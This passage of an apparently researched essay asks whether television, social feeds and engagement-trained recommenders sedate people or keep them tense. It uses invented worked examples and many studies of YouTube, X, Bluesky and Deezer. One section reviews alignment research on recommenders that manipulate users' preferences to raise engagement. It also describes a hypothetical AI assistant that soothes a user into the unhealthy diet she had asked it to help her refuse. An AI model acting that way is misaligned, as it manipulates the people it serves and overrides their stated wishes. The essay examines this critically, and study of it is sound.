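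Schüll's ethnographic evidence consists of observation and gamblers' own accounts, so it can't show how far their tension or energy fell. Gamblers also lose money, which could make anyone feel depleted. Still, machine gamblers press buttons constantly, so her work shows that a person can be numb without sitting passively, which studies of television could not show.

Baughan and colleagues looked for a milder state, which they call normative dissociation, in people using social media. It is ordinary absorption in which people lose some awareness of themselves, their surroundings and the time, as when drivers reach home with no memory of the road. It is not a disorder, and people often seek it out in a novel or a film.

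The researchers built a Twitter app called Chirp, and 43 people in the United States used it for four weeks. After three minutes of use, and every 15 minutes after that, the app asked users how much they agreed that they were using Chirp "without really paying attention to what I am doing." Eighteen people agreed at least once, for a total of 58 times. In interviews, 7 of 11 participants described losing themselves in social media, and one described coming back to find that two hours had passed. Some were angry about the lost time, while others had enjoyed a relaxing break.

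The question measures attention, not arousal. A person can scroll inattentively because they are calm, bored or worried about something else. The study therefore shows that some people lose awareness while scrolling, a state the European Commission has called "autopilot" in connection with TikTok. It does not show that scrolling soothes them.

It also suggests a different reason for staying too long. Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi's viewer senses that stopping will feel worse, whereas Baughan and colleagues' user may not consider stopping at all. If lost awareness is the main cause, a reminder should be enough to get people to stop, but people who are avoiding a worse feeling will often see it and carry on. For two of the four weeks, Chirp showed a message every 20 minutes with the length of the session and a choice to continue or exit. Thirteen people used it to leave, 28 times in total. They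 left at the first message six times, and the other 22 times they had already dismissed it at least once, in one case nine times. Lost awareness can hardly be the whole explanation, though some people may have dismissed the message without reading it.

Later research has tested ways to restore awareness. *Seeing Your Mindless Face* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that showing people an image of themselves interrupted mindless viewing and helped them stop watching short videos. People were most willing to use a plain black screen, which the researchers had included as a control. In interviews, they said they preferred their faint reflection in it to a live camera image.

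The evidence that short videos make people lose track of time is weaker than users' stories suggest. Jiang, Yan and Yang (2025), in *Losing Track of Time on TikTok?*, had 56 students watch their own short-video feeds and read articles for equal periods, either about 5 minutes or about 16. The students' estimates of how long each activity had lasted did not differ significantly. The experiment was too small to detect a modest difference, and 16 minutes in a laboratory poorly represents an evening of watching at home, but the result does not support the idea that short videos distort people's sense of time more than reading does.

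### The case for an evening on the sofa

Researchers who study recovery from work see passive leisure more favourably. In the theory that Kuykendall and colleagues draw on, a day's demands put the body into an activated state, which causes fatigue if it never subsides. People recover when they stop thinking about work and do something that requires little self-control. Watching television requires almost none, so it should help them recover well.

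Kuykendall and colleagues found support for this in a separate study of 264 workers. Television helped people forget about work as well as other leisure did. It was also as relaxing as the others, and considerably more relaxing than exercise. Baughan and colleagues cite research connecting recovery through media with greater vitality and better cognitive performance afterwards, which is close to the opposite of sedation. They also cite interviews in which people said that phone games they called mindless gave them a useful break.

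Guilt may explain why an evening of viewing or gaming refreshes one person and not another. For *The guilty couch potato*, Reinecke, Hartmann and Eden asked 471 people how they had felt after work or school the day before and what media they had used. Those who were most worn out were more likely to see their viewing or gaming as procrastination. They felt guilty about it, and the guiltier they felt, the less they recovered. In *Being a Couch Potato*, Reinecke told Pacific Standard that people should think of media use as "a deserved treat after a long working day."

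If so, television's critics could be helping to cause the bad feelings they report. But the survey can't show whether the guilt came first. As the British Psychological Society pointed out, people might feel guilty because television failed to refresh them. Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi also noticed guilt among their viewers and report that it is much more common in the middle class. If guilt causes the after-effects, less affluent viewers should have milder ones, which researchers could check.

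The broader objection is that television became a scapegoat. *Hidden addiction* (Sussman and Moran, 2013) describes an essay arguing that people blamed television for social ills partly because they were used to comparing it to a drug. It also cites a study in which college students who watched more television drank less and used fewer drugs. The objection also applies to the beeper evidence, which is all self-reported. Someone who has heard for years that television turns people into vegetables may notice feeling dull after watching it but overlook the same dullness after reading a novel.

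"Television" also covers very different experiences. *Everything Will Flow* (2005) describes devoted fans who unplug the telephone and disconnect the doorbell ten minutes before *24* begins. But in Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi's studies, people usually watched because they had time, rather than to see a particular programme, and nearly two thirds of the time they were doing something else as well. The average after-effect therefore mostly describes casual viewing, and an absorbing drama may have quite a different one.

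### Tired before or tired because of it

The most serious problem with the beeper findings is that tired people choose television. Someone who is exhausted and turns on a quiz show at nine may feel dull at eleven because of the day's work, the late hour or the show. The comparison with reading doesn't settle this, because people who are too tired to concentrate seldom pick up a book. Readers may report better concentration afterwards because they had more of it to begin with.

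Kuykendall and colleagues fixed part of the problem by comparing people with themselves. Csikszentmihalyi and Kubey's 1981 comparison had averaged across everyone who did each activity, so its results may have reflected differences between people who watch television and people who play sports. But the same person may still watch television mostly on bad evenings.

There is better evidence that bad feelings lead to viewing. In *Watching your troubles away*, people who had just been told they had failed at something watched television for longer than a control group, and people told they had succeeded watched for less time. The experimenters controlled the feedback, so the viewing can't have caused the bad feeling. *A Daily Diary Investigation of the Link Between Television Watching and Positive Affect* (Bayraktaroglu, Gunaydin and colleagues, 2018) used telephone interviews with 1,668 American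 adults on eight consecutive days. More television on one day did not predict a less positive mood the next. A less positive mood did predict more television the next day, but the effect was tiny. A drop of one point on a scale from 0 to 4 went with about four extra minutes, and people watched for almost two hours a day on average.

That diary study is good evidence against a lasting effect on mood, but it cannot rule out an hour or two of dullness after viewing. Its mood score also combined "calm and peaceful" with "full of life" and "active", so a fall in energy could have cancelled out a rise in calm.

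Another way to test whether viewing causes passivity is to take television away and see whether people become more energetic. Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi describe a review by Charles Winick of households that had lost their sets or given them up. The first three or four days were the worst, with boredom, anxiety and arguments, and families were commonly adapting by the second week. These accounts show how much people relied on television, but they are largely anecdotal and don't measure energy. Tannis MacBeth Williams studied a mountain town before and after it got television and found that residents became worse at persevering with tasks and less tolerant of unstructured time. Her result is the best sign of a real long-term effect, though other things may have changed in the town too.

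Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi think boredom and loneliness generally lead people to watch television rather than the other way round, though they allow for some influence in both directions. The same is probably true of tiredness. To find out how much television adds to tiredness, researchers would have to take equally tired people at the same time of night, randomly assign them to watch, read or sit quietly, and ask how alert they feel an hour after they stop.

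### Telling rest from sedation

Alertness an hour after use is the most direct sign of sedation, because sedation has to outlast use. *Can't Stop* (2026), a field study of ways to interrupt scrolling, had users rate their sleepiness from 1 ("extremely alert") to 9 ("extremely sleepy") and rate separately how pleasant they felt. Researchers could ask the sleepiness question again an hour after someone puts the phone down, then compare the answer with the same person's answer on a similar evening without the phone. For someone who watches in bed, they should ask the next morning instead, since that person was hoping to be asleep within the hour.

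It is harder to measure whether the person dealt with the cause of the distress, because some distress has no remedy. An air-traffic controller who has finished a terrible shift has nothing left to fix, but someone with an unpaid bill still has to deal with it. Researchers therefore need to ask beforehand whether the person could do anything about the cause, and check a few days later whether the person did it. A delay of one night means little, since someone who watches television and pays the bill the next morning with a clear head has probably rested. Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi worried about viewers who feel better but would gain more from "taking active steps" to change their lives. *Watching your troubles away* found that watching television made people less aware of falling short of their own standards, which suggests how this could happen.

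Staying longer than intended is the easiest sign to record, because an app can ask people at the start how long they plan to stay and compare the answer with its log. It is also the weakest sign on its own. A man who stays up half an hour late to finish a good film, wakes up refreshed and pays his bill has watched longer than he planned without being sedated. Another man may plan four hours of television every night, watch exactly four, and then be too listless to open his bill for the rest of the evening.

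## How a system trained on use could learn to soothe

Zillmann thought viewers find out by accident which programmes relieve a bad mood, then go back to whatever worked. A recommender can learn the same connection from its logs. If tense people watch calm videos for longer, a system trained on viewing time will tend to serve more calm videos, even without labels identifying which videos are calm.

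### The loop

Suppose a woman opens a video app at ten in the evening, still tense after an argument with her sister. The app requests a batch of videos from a server without asking how she feels, and the server chooses them from an enormous catalog.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how this choice works on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The system first narrows billions of videos to several million candidates. It represents each user by an embedding, a long list of numbers inferred from what that person has watched, and adds facts about the videos and the situation, such as the place and the time of day. For each candidate, it predicts how long the user will watch and whether the user will like or share it. It combines these predictions into one score, with weights that reflect the company's business goals,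 and sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the phone.

YouTube's engineers published a similar model in 2016, which Habib and Nithyanand (2025), in *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, summarize. The probability that a person watches video *i* next is

P(i) = exp(vᵢ · u) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ · u)

Here *u* is the list of numbers that represents the person and the situation, and *vᵢ* is the list that represents the video. Their product is large when the two lists match. The sum runs over all the candidate videos, so the probabilities add up to one. The inputs to *u* include the person's watch history, searches and demographic details, the current video, the time of day and the type of device, but not the person's mood.

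The woman swipes past a political argument after three seconds and watches a potter for eleven minutes. The app records both. At the next update, the model's predicted viewing time for pottery rises slightly for people with similar histories at similar hours, so the next tense visitor is a little more likely to see a potter. No engineer has to write a rule about calm. X's published code leaves little room for such a rule, since PPC Land reports that the company removed every hand-engineered feature and left the model to learn from users' behaviour.

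Platforms find it more convenient to track people's behaviour than to ask them what they want. *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that, by the time YouTube changed its target, researchers had established that behavioural signals are more plentiful than ratings and reflect what people do rather than what they say.

A system with no mood label can still respond to mood indirectly. If many people are tense on weekday evenings, a model that takes the hour as an input will serve evening visitors differently. Real systems therefore fall somewhere between not detecting mood at all and detecting it perfectly.

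### Calm and rousing items

All the numbers in this example are invented. A platform has only calm items and rousing items, and its visitors arrive either tense or bored. The table gives the average minutes they watch.

| Visitor | Calm items | Rousing items |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 20 | 8 |
| Bored | 6 | 14 |

These numbers assume excitatory homeostasis, the prediction that Bryant and Zillmann tested with mixed results for stressed viewers. If *p* is the share of visits in which the visitor is tense, the average minutes per visit are

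calm items: 20p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 14p  
rousing items: 8p + 14(1 − p) = 14 − 6p

The two averages are equal when *p* is 0.4. Above that point, a system that cannot detect mood gets the most minutes by serving calm items to everyone. At *p* = 0.6, calm items average 14.4 minutes and rousing ones 10.4. The bored visitors, who account for 40% of visits, also get calm items and leave after 6 minutes instead of the 14 they would stay with rousing ones. A system that detects mood can serve each group the items that keep it longest, for an average of 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 14 = 17.6 minutes.

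A platform that gets better at inferring mood could become calmer or livelier, depending on what it served before. At *p* = 0.6, detecting mood reduces the share of visits with calm items from 100% to 60%. At *p* = 0.3, a system that can't detect mood serves only rousing items, because they yield 12.2 minutes of use against 10.2 for calm ones, and detection raises the calm share from zero to 30%.

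The system also has to try calm items before it can learn that they work. Suppose *p* has been 0.3 for a long time, so the system serves only rousing items and retains an old estimate of 10.2 minutes for calm ones. A stressful year then raises *p* to 0.6. The average for rousing items falls to 10.4, which is still above the old estimate, so the system keeps serving them, although calm items would now average 14.4. It will learn this only if it sometimes serves calm items as a test. Luo and colleagues describe a similar trap, which they call an "inaction zone". A system that rarely shows a category gets little evidence about it, and so has no basis for showing it more.

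### What the target rewards

Suppose the company instead trains the system on shares. Tense visitors share calm items on 2 of every 100 visits and rousing items on 5. Bored visitors share calm items on 1 and rousing items on 6. At *p* = 0.6, calm items get 1.6 shares per 100 visits and rousing items get 5.4. Rousing items get more shares in both moods, so the system would favor them at any value of *p*, even if it could detect moods perfectly. The feed changes from all calm to all rousing, although visitors' feelings and viewing habits are the same as before.

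The sharing numbers are invented too, but the assumption behind them has some support. Habib and Nithyanand cite several studies in which people were more likely to share material that provoked strong, activated emotions.

Most platforms combine several measures, so which items score higher depends on how the measures are weighted. At *p* = 0.6, a calm item gets 4 more minutes of viewing per visit than a rousing one but 0.038 fewer shares. The calm item therefore scores higher if the company values a share at less than 4 / 0.038, or about 105 minutes of viewing, and the rousing item scores higher above that value.

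YouTube, for example, changed the target of its recommendations in 2012. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* describes how, around 2011, engineers used machine learning to maximize clicks. Views surged, but people often hopped quickly between videos instead of finishing long ones. In March 2012, YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* compared ranking by clicks to recommending a television show because many people had flicked past it. It announced that time watched would count for more than clicks from the following week. A later YouTube post explained that the site now favoured videos that lengthened the whole visit, including whatever the person watched next. The post summed up the result as "less clicking, more watching" and said that total viewing time had risen immediately.

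This shows that a new target can quickly change how people use a site. Whether YouTube became calmer is unclear, because the company reported viewing time rather than arousal, and a thriller or a long political argument can also keep people watching. The new target did remove a disadvantage for restful videos, which someone can watch for an hour after a single click.

YouTube also treated longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found. Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi reported that heavy television viewers tended to enjoy their viewing less than light viewers did, which is a reason to doubt that inference.

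The change probably also affected what people made. YouTube warned creators that it would give less prominence to videos that didn't keep people engaged. This complicates the definition of a drift toward soothing, which excludes any rise in calm that comes from the available content. If a watch-time target leads creators to upload more videos of train journeys, optimization for use has made the feed calmer by changing the content. A study that holds the stock of videos constant would miss this and measure only the effect of ranking.

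Restrictions on provocative content could also move a recommender toward calming content. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that a rule against promoting false information doesn't tell a news recommender which stories to select instead. Likewise, a platform that demotes outrage but still trains on watch time will move toward whatever else people watch for a long time, which in the two-item example would be only the calm items.

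### When viewing changes the next visit

So far, *p* has stayed the same whatever the system serves. But if calm items affect how people feel the next day, serving them changes the data the system learns from. Suppose *p* starts at 0.6 and a system that cannot detect mood serves calm items to everyone.

If the viewing gives people lasting relief, the system corrects itself, because fewer people arrive tense and demand for calm items falls. If *p* falls by 0.05 a month, it reaches 0.4 after four months, and just below that point the system starts to favor rousing items. If those make people tense again, *p* rises and the system returns to calm items.

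If the effect ends with the visit, *p* stays at 0.6, and the system settles on calm items and its output stops changing. A researcher who began measuring after that would find no rise in calm, even though optimization for use had produced the calm feed.

Calm viewing might also leave people more tense later, perhaps because they have put off a bill or a difficult conversation. If *p* rises by 0.05 a month, it reaches 0.8 after four months. Calm items then average 17.2 minutes and rousing ones 9.2, so the advantage of calm items has doubled from 4 minutes to 8. The system keeps choosing calm items, and the company's figures improve throughout. In a system that detects mood, the share of visits with calm items would rise from 60% to 80% over the same four months. A researcher who adjusted for users' moods would wrongly conclude that the system had not contributed to this rise, when it had caused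 the change in mood.

The share of tense visits can also rise without anyone becoming more tense. Of every 100 visits, 60 are tense and 40 are bored, and the bored visitors keep getting calm items that they abandon after 6 minutes. Suppose they stop making 10 of those 40 visits. Then *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.67 and the average visit lengthens from 14.4 minutes to 15.3. A company that tracks minutes per visit would count this as progress, although nobody is watching for longer and total viewing has fallen from 1,440 minutes to 1,380.

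These numbers also give any system that plans beyond the current visit an incentive to have people arrive tense. A tense visit can yield 20 minutes and a bored one at most 14, so a system that detects mood averages 14 + 6p minutes, where p is the share of visitors who arrive tense. Calm items that gave lasting relief would therefore reduce future viewing, while items that held people tonight and left them tense tomorrow would increase it. The incentive would reverse if bored visitors watched rousing items for 25 minutes, because bored visits would then yield more viewing than tense ones.

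### Following a mood, regulating it and shifting it

A system follows a mood when it serves what people in that mood tend to watch. It regulates a mood when its items change how the person feels, during the visit or afterwards. It shifts moods when it changes how people generally feel on arrival, which in the example means changing *p*. A recommender can follow a mood without regulating or shifting moods. For example, the potter might hold the woman's attention for eleven minutes and leave her as upset with her sister as before.

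Some researchers design recommenders to respond to people's feelings. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) reviews 207 papers on such systems and distinguishes those that respond to emotions, moods or lasting attitudes. The mood-aware systems typically infer mood from a person's behaviour and circumstances. An ordinary recommender could come to follow mood by accident in the same way.

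In *Empathic Responding for Digital Interpersonal Emotion Regulation via Content Recommendation*, Verma, Islam and colleagues (2024) object that most such systems match people's current emotions and do little to help them reach better ones. Their system recommends Reddit posts that fit strategies for regulating emotion, including relaxation, distraction and empathic responding. In a survey, people preferred its empathic recommendations to those based on distraction or avoidance. But the system is still rewarded for interactions such as clicks and upvotes, so it could learn to recommend posts that people like even if their mood stays the same.

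A music recommender can use the same formula to match a listener's mood or to change it. Zeng (2025), in *Enhancing Music Recommendation with User Mood Input*, built a website that places each song on a map of valence and energy, much like Russell's. The listener marks the mood they want on the map, and the system weights each song by exp(−D/k), where *D* is the song's distance from that point and *k* controls how random the selection is. Listeners rated the results higher than recommendations that ignored mood. A tense listener can use this system to ask for calm songs, but if listeners entered their present mood instead, the same formula would favor tense ones.

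A newer system, *MeloTune* (2026), makes the question optional. On the listener's phone, it learns about arousal from song details and what the person plays and skips.

The streaming service Deezer launched its Flow button in 2014 to play an endless personal mix based on listening habits. The mix ignored mood, and *Flow Moods* (Bontempelli, Chapus and colleagues, 2022) reports that some users complained of hearing calming songs while exercising or at a party, although they liked those songs when working or relaxing. Likes and skips were a clumsy way to correct this. As with the bored visitors in the example, the system gave these users something calming because they had enjoyed it in another mood.

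Deezer's solution, available since October 2021, is to let users choose one of six moods: Chill, Focus, Melancholy, Motivation, Party, or You & Me. Music experts at the company labelled thousands of songs by hand, and six classifiers trained on those labels estimate from the sound how well millions of other songs fit each mood. The service then picks songs close to the user's taste that score above a threshold for the chosen mood.

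Over two weeks in April 2022, Deezer listeners streamed Motivation the most, and they chose Chill only slightly more on Sundays than on other days. This is some evidence against the idea that people generally want calm, at least among listeners who can say what they want. But Deezer describes Motivation as music for workouts, and people watching a video feed in bed may want something quite different.

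### Systems that change the people they learn from

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change their own input data. It distinguishes changes in who uses a service from changes in what a particular user wants. In the example, the first kind happens when the bored visitors leave, and the second when a regular visitor becomes tenser. The paper doesn't treat such changes as bad in themselves. A good collision alarm helps drivers avoid the crashes it predicts, and a feed that left people less tense would also be changing its own data.

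Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner would not learn to act on it, however long it trained. The reward for keeping visitors tense would normally be hidden from a system that scores each visit separately, because the gain comes on later visits. They show that changing the training method can expose such an incentive even when the target stays the same. They used population-based training, which trains many versions of a system in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. A version that has made its users easier to predict scores well and gets copied.

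They tested this on a simulated news service. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The researchers had built these reactions into the simulation, so the experiment cannot show that real readers change this way. It does suggest a risk in ordinary product testing. A company that runs several versions of a feed for a month and keeps the one people view most may select one that leaves them tense, even if each version trains only on the current visit.

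In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared two recommenders on simulated users whose preferences could change. One maximized immediate engagement. The other used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to maximize engagement over many steps. Both pushed users toward preferences that made their choices more predictable, but the long-term recommender did so to a greater degree.

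The researchers also calculated how engaging the chosen items would have been for users with their original preferences, and for users whose preferences had developed under a recommender that chose at random. They gave a third system credit for both of these measures as well as for engagement.

| Recommender | Engagement | Score under original preferences | Score under preferences formed with random items |
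|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with credit on all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got the most engagement by serving items that its users would not have wanted at the start. Rewarding it on the other two measures as well fixed this, but engagement fell by about 30%, enough for a company to notice. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation to give the long-term system an incentive to manipulate preferences. The simulation also models tastes, not moods, so applying its results to calm is an inference.

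*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, gives an example closer to sedation. A hypothetical user, Alice, has health problems and asks an AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It therefore supports her bad diet, and she ends up content, without the distress that gave her a reason to address her health problems.

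The 2024 paper measures influence against what would have happened if the system had done nothing. It also shows that training a system to plan over a shorter horizon doesn't remove every incentive to influence people. Clickbait is rewarded immediately and loses trust later, so a system with a short horizon will use it, while one with a longer horizon may not. In the invented example, serving calm items to tense visitors is rewarded within a single visit, so a shorter horizon would not prevent it. It would only weaken the incentive to keep people tense for future visits.

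*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how much a system may shift a person's preferences, both in total and in a single step, compared with a baseline system. If a company applied such limits to mood, a slow rise in tension might stay within the limit on each step but would eventually reach the limit on the total. The company would still need to measure users' moods, which an ordinary recommender never records.

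Luo and colleagues studied the loop in an experiment on a Chinese video platform. In spring 2022, the platform had 28 celebrities record short, friendly messages telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the system raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until each user had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

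The group that was supposed to sleep more used the app 14.75% more at night during the campaign week, and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks later, long after the boost had ended, its night use was still 3.6% higher. The researchers conclude that people's reactions to the videos gave the system new information about their interest in celebrities and related entertainment, which it used to change their feeds.

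The random assignment shows that the campaign increased use. The explanation is less certain, because the researchers inferred the system's update from the feeds. The share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.58% of its usual level in the following eight weeks, while games rose by 3.89%, from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%. People who stay up later may also watch different things, which could explain part of the change.

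The feeds did not become noticeably calmer. They showed more games, anime and sport, and less about books, music and art. If a celebrity's sleepy message holds someone's attention, the system may learn that this person likes celebrities, or other things that celebrity fans watch. The system can learn to soothe only if calm videos share features it can detect, so that when a video of a potter does well, it recommends videos of rain and trains as well as more pottery.

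### When no drift would occur

The example favours calm items because tense visitors watch them for so long. If they watched for 12 minutes instead of 20, which is still 50% longer than they watch rousing items, calm items would average 6 + 6*p* minutes. A system that couldn't detect mood would then switch to calm items only when more than two thirds of visits were tense, and at *p* = 0.6 it would serve rousing items to everyone. If tense people preferred absorbing programmes to quiet ones, as the flight-simulator experiment suggests they might, even a system that detected mood perfectly would gain no viewing time by soothing them.

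Even when tense people stay longer with calm videos, a system may not learn to recommend them. It may be optimized for shares or comments instead, it may not have tested enough calm videos, or it may have too few suitable ones to show. Once a system has learned how its users respond, how calm its recommendations are won't change until the users' moods, the available videos or the optimization target changes.

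People can also interrupt the loop themselves by searching for what they want or, on Deezer, choosing a mood. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their views from drifting too far from where they began. In some conditions, this leaves them better off even though they consume less. Someone who recognizes that an hour of rain videos makes it harder to deal with an unpaid bill could also ignore some recommendations, but a person who is half asleep may not be able to.

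Calm videos may even score too high on a target based on watch time. A viewer who falls asleep after ten minutes adds ten minutes if the app then pauses, and perhaps eight hours if it plays until morning. If the company stopped counting watch time when nobody had touched the screen for a while, rain videos would lose much of their advantage under this target.

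## What studies of feeds show, and what they leave out

In the invented example, the same visitors could get a calm feed or a rousing one, depending on what the company counted. Researchers who study real feeds have mostly looked for anger and found a good deal of it, while far fewer have looked for calm.

### The evidence for anger

Critics of engagement ranking argue that people react to posts that anger them, so a model trained on reactions ranks such posts higher than a neutral ordering would. In their view, users then see more anger than they would in an unranked feed of the accounts they follow, and more than they say they want. Researchers can test this causal claim by showing the same people a ranked feed and an unranked one.

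In a February 2023 study of 806 American Twitter users, researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had selected for each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants went through both sets in random order. For each tweet, they rated how much anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness the author expressed and how much of each emotion they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

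The algorithm's tweets expressed much more anger than those in the chronological feed (0.47 standard deviations) and somewhat more anxiety (0.23) and sadness (0.22). Among political tweets, 62% of the algorithm's selection expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility toward the other political side, compared with 38%. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they wanted its political tweets less than the chronological ones. When the researchers re-sorted the tweets by what people said they wanted, anger fell and happiness rose.

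These results also bear on soothing, because participants reported their own feelings. The algorithm's tweets left them angrier (0.27) and more anxious (0.12), and anxiety is part of what Thayer called tense arousal. On average, Twitter's algorithm therefore made people slightly more tense than a plain list of recent tweets did. It also made them happier (0.12), but "happiness" covers both delight and contentment, and participants weren't asked whether they felt calm or drowsy.

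A platform could produce this result unintentionally. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). They scored posts on 19 values from a standard psychological list, including humility and hedonism, and compared each person's "Following" feed with the "For You" feed that X's algorithm selects. According to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach "For You" than posts that matched them.

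In Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers attribute the mismatch between people's values and the posts they see on X to replies. People like many posts that match their values, but they often reply to posts that clash with them. Replies are rarer than likes, and X's algorithm gives each one far more weight. The mismatch was more than four times larger for Democrats than for Republicans, apparently because Democrats object more to the posts they reply to.

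The researchers measured values, however, so the outrage in Stanford's headline is partly an inference. The algorithm most strongly promoted posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and it demoted posts about looking after people and protecting nature. Someone can disagree with a post about tradition without being outraged by it.

William Brady and his colleagues had more control over the ranking because the social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds for it. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how they randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest posts first, and one reduced the influence of extreme and very prolific accounts. Moral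 outrage and political content were about 37% more common in the engagement feed than in the newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80% more common after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives 57.3% for political posts alone after the election, so the gap was probably larger for outrage.

The engagement feed did not noticeably change what participants posted, liked or shared. Hardly anyone in the study engaged with the hostile posts, and Brady attributes their spread to a small group of very active users. This weakens one step in the usual argument, because a feed can become angry when only a minority clicks on anger. An angry feed is therefore little evidence of what keeps a typical reader scrolling.

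### Accounts that went looking for anger

Habib and Nithyanand studied whether YouTube recommends more angry videos to people who already seek them out. They ran 560 automated accounts, which started from videos about news, fitness, gaming or random subjects. Each account chose its next video from YouTube's list of 20 recommendations 100 times. One group always chose the video whose transcript scored highest for angry words. Other groups looked for grievance, group identity, negative language or positive language. A control group chose at random, and another group chose by how often the letter "h" appeared, a preference no real viewer would have.

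Recommendations to the anger-seeking accounts scored 90% to 271% higher for anger than those to the control accounts, depending on the starting subject. For the letter "h", the increase was 20% to 32% and was statistically significant for only one of the four subjects.

Most of the extra anger seems to have come from the video on the screen rather than from what YouTube had learned about the account. When the researchers requested recommendations for the same videos with the account signed in, the lists scored about 6% to 9% lower for anger than when it was signed out, so the accounts' histories slightly weakened the effect. YouTube was therefore recommending videos like the one the account had just chosen, much as it would offer more pottery after a pottery video.

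These figures are provisional. The draft leaves some sample details blank, and its text reports little reinforcement of positive language in news and fitness, while its table shows significant increases of 49% and 41%. The discrepancy matters because positive language is the closest thing to calm that the accounts looked for. It is only a rough proxy, since a cheerful prank video can score as high as a bedtime story.

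### Feeds with less anger in them

If anger keeps people on a platform, they should use it less when their feed is less angry. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested alternative feeds on 9,386 people for six months around the same election. Some participants kept their usual feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, while a browser extension gave the others one of five alternatives. One moved compassionate or curious posts up and insulting or outraged posts down. Another added news from credible sources, and a third replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans.

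On average, the alternatives reduced active use by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but increased it by about 19 on X. The increase on X, though small, suggests that its existing feed did not maximize active use. This fits Epstein and colleagues' account, since an algorithm that learns mainly from replies may pass over posts that people would spend longer reading without replying.

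The pooled figure is weak evidence that calm kept people on X. It includes people whose feeds had extra news, which few would choose for relaxation, and the researchers didn't measure arousal. They found no effect on well-being. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 standard deviations), mainly because of the added news and a feed that challenged political stereotypes. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so it missed phone use, such as scrolling in bed.

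In the Bluesky experiment, people whose feed limited extreme accounts said after the election that they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. Kellogg Insight describes this as a "calmer and more enjoyable" experience that could also help companies keep their users. But "calmer" refers to the posts. Neither account of the experiment reports how calm the participants felt, and people may enjoy a feed more because it is livelier or more varied.

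### Images edited to be less exciting

Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues (2025), in *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media*, changed the emotional intensity of the content itself to help people spend less time online. They reasoned that if exciting content holds people, less exciting content should make it easier to leave. But someone who stays to feel calm should find less exciting content harder to leave.

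The researchers first trained a model on 20,460 images that people had rated for valence and arousal. They then used its predictions to edit pictures toward neutral valence and the lowest possible arousal. One technique adjusted properties such as brightness and contrast, and another altered the picture's visual style. The third used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to redraw parts of the scene. It might cover bare shoulders, change a facial expression or make someone look older. It also sometimes changed people's apparent skin tone, which the researchers consider a serious ethical problem.

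In a rating study, 56 people judged the original pictures, the three kinds of edit and plain grayscale versions. Only the redrawn pictures moved ratings toward the target without looking worse. They did so by changing what the pictures showed, although the researchers had also wanted to stay close to the originals. People found the redrawn pictures less arousing than the originals (Cohen's *d* of −0.45) and rated their quality about the same. Redrawing also raised the pictures' valence from slightly unpleasant to about neutral. Grayscale lowered arousal too (−0.68), but made the pictures less pleasant and lowered their perceived quality.

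The researchers then put the pictures into a feed. They registered their predictions in advance and could analyse data from 182 of the 188 participants who remained after exclusions. After a two-minute relaxation video, participants browsed Instagram posts about fitness and travel, with original, grayscale or redrawn images. After 30 seconds, they could press a button to move to a second feed of unedited posts. Everyone browsed for five minutes in total, so time in the first feed could range from 30 to 300 seconds.

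Average time in the first feed did not differ between the three groups (p = .874). Eleven people stayed there for the full five minutes. Among the 171 who left earlier, people with redrawn or grayscale images left sooner than people with the originals (*d* = −0.44 and −0.38), but the researchers had not planned this analysis.

The earlier exits from the edited feeds could suggest that less exciting images make it easier to leave, but most of the people who never left were also in the edited feeds. Six were in the redrawn feed, four in the grayscale feed and one in the original feed, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .190). Still, leaving these eleven people out removes the longest stays, mostly from the feeds that were supposed to make leaving easier. The edited images may have bored some participants and suited others, with no change in the average.

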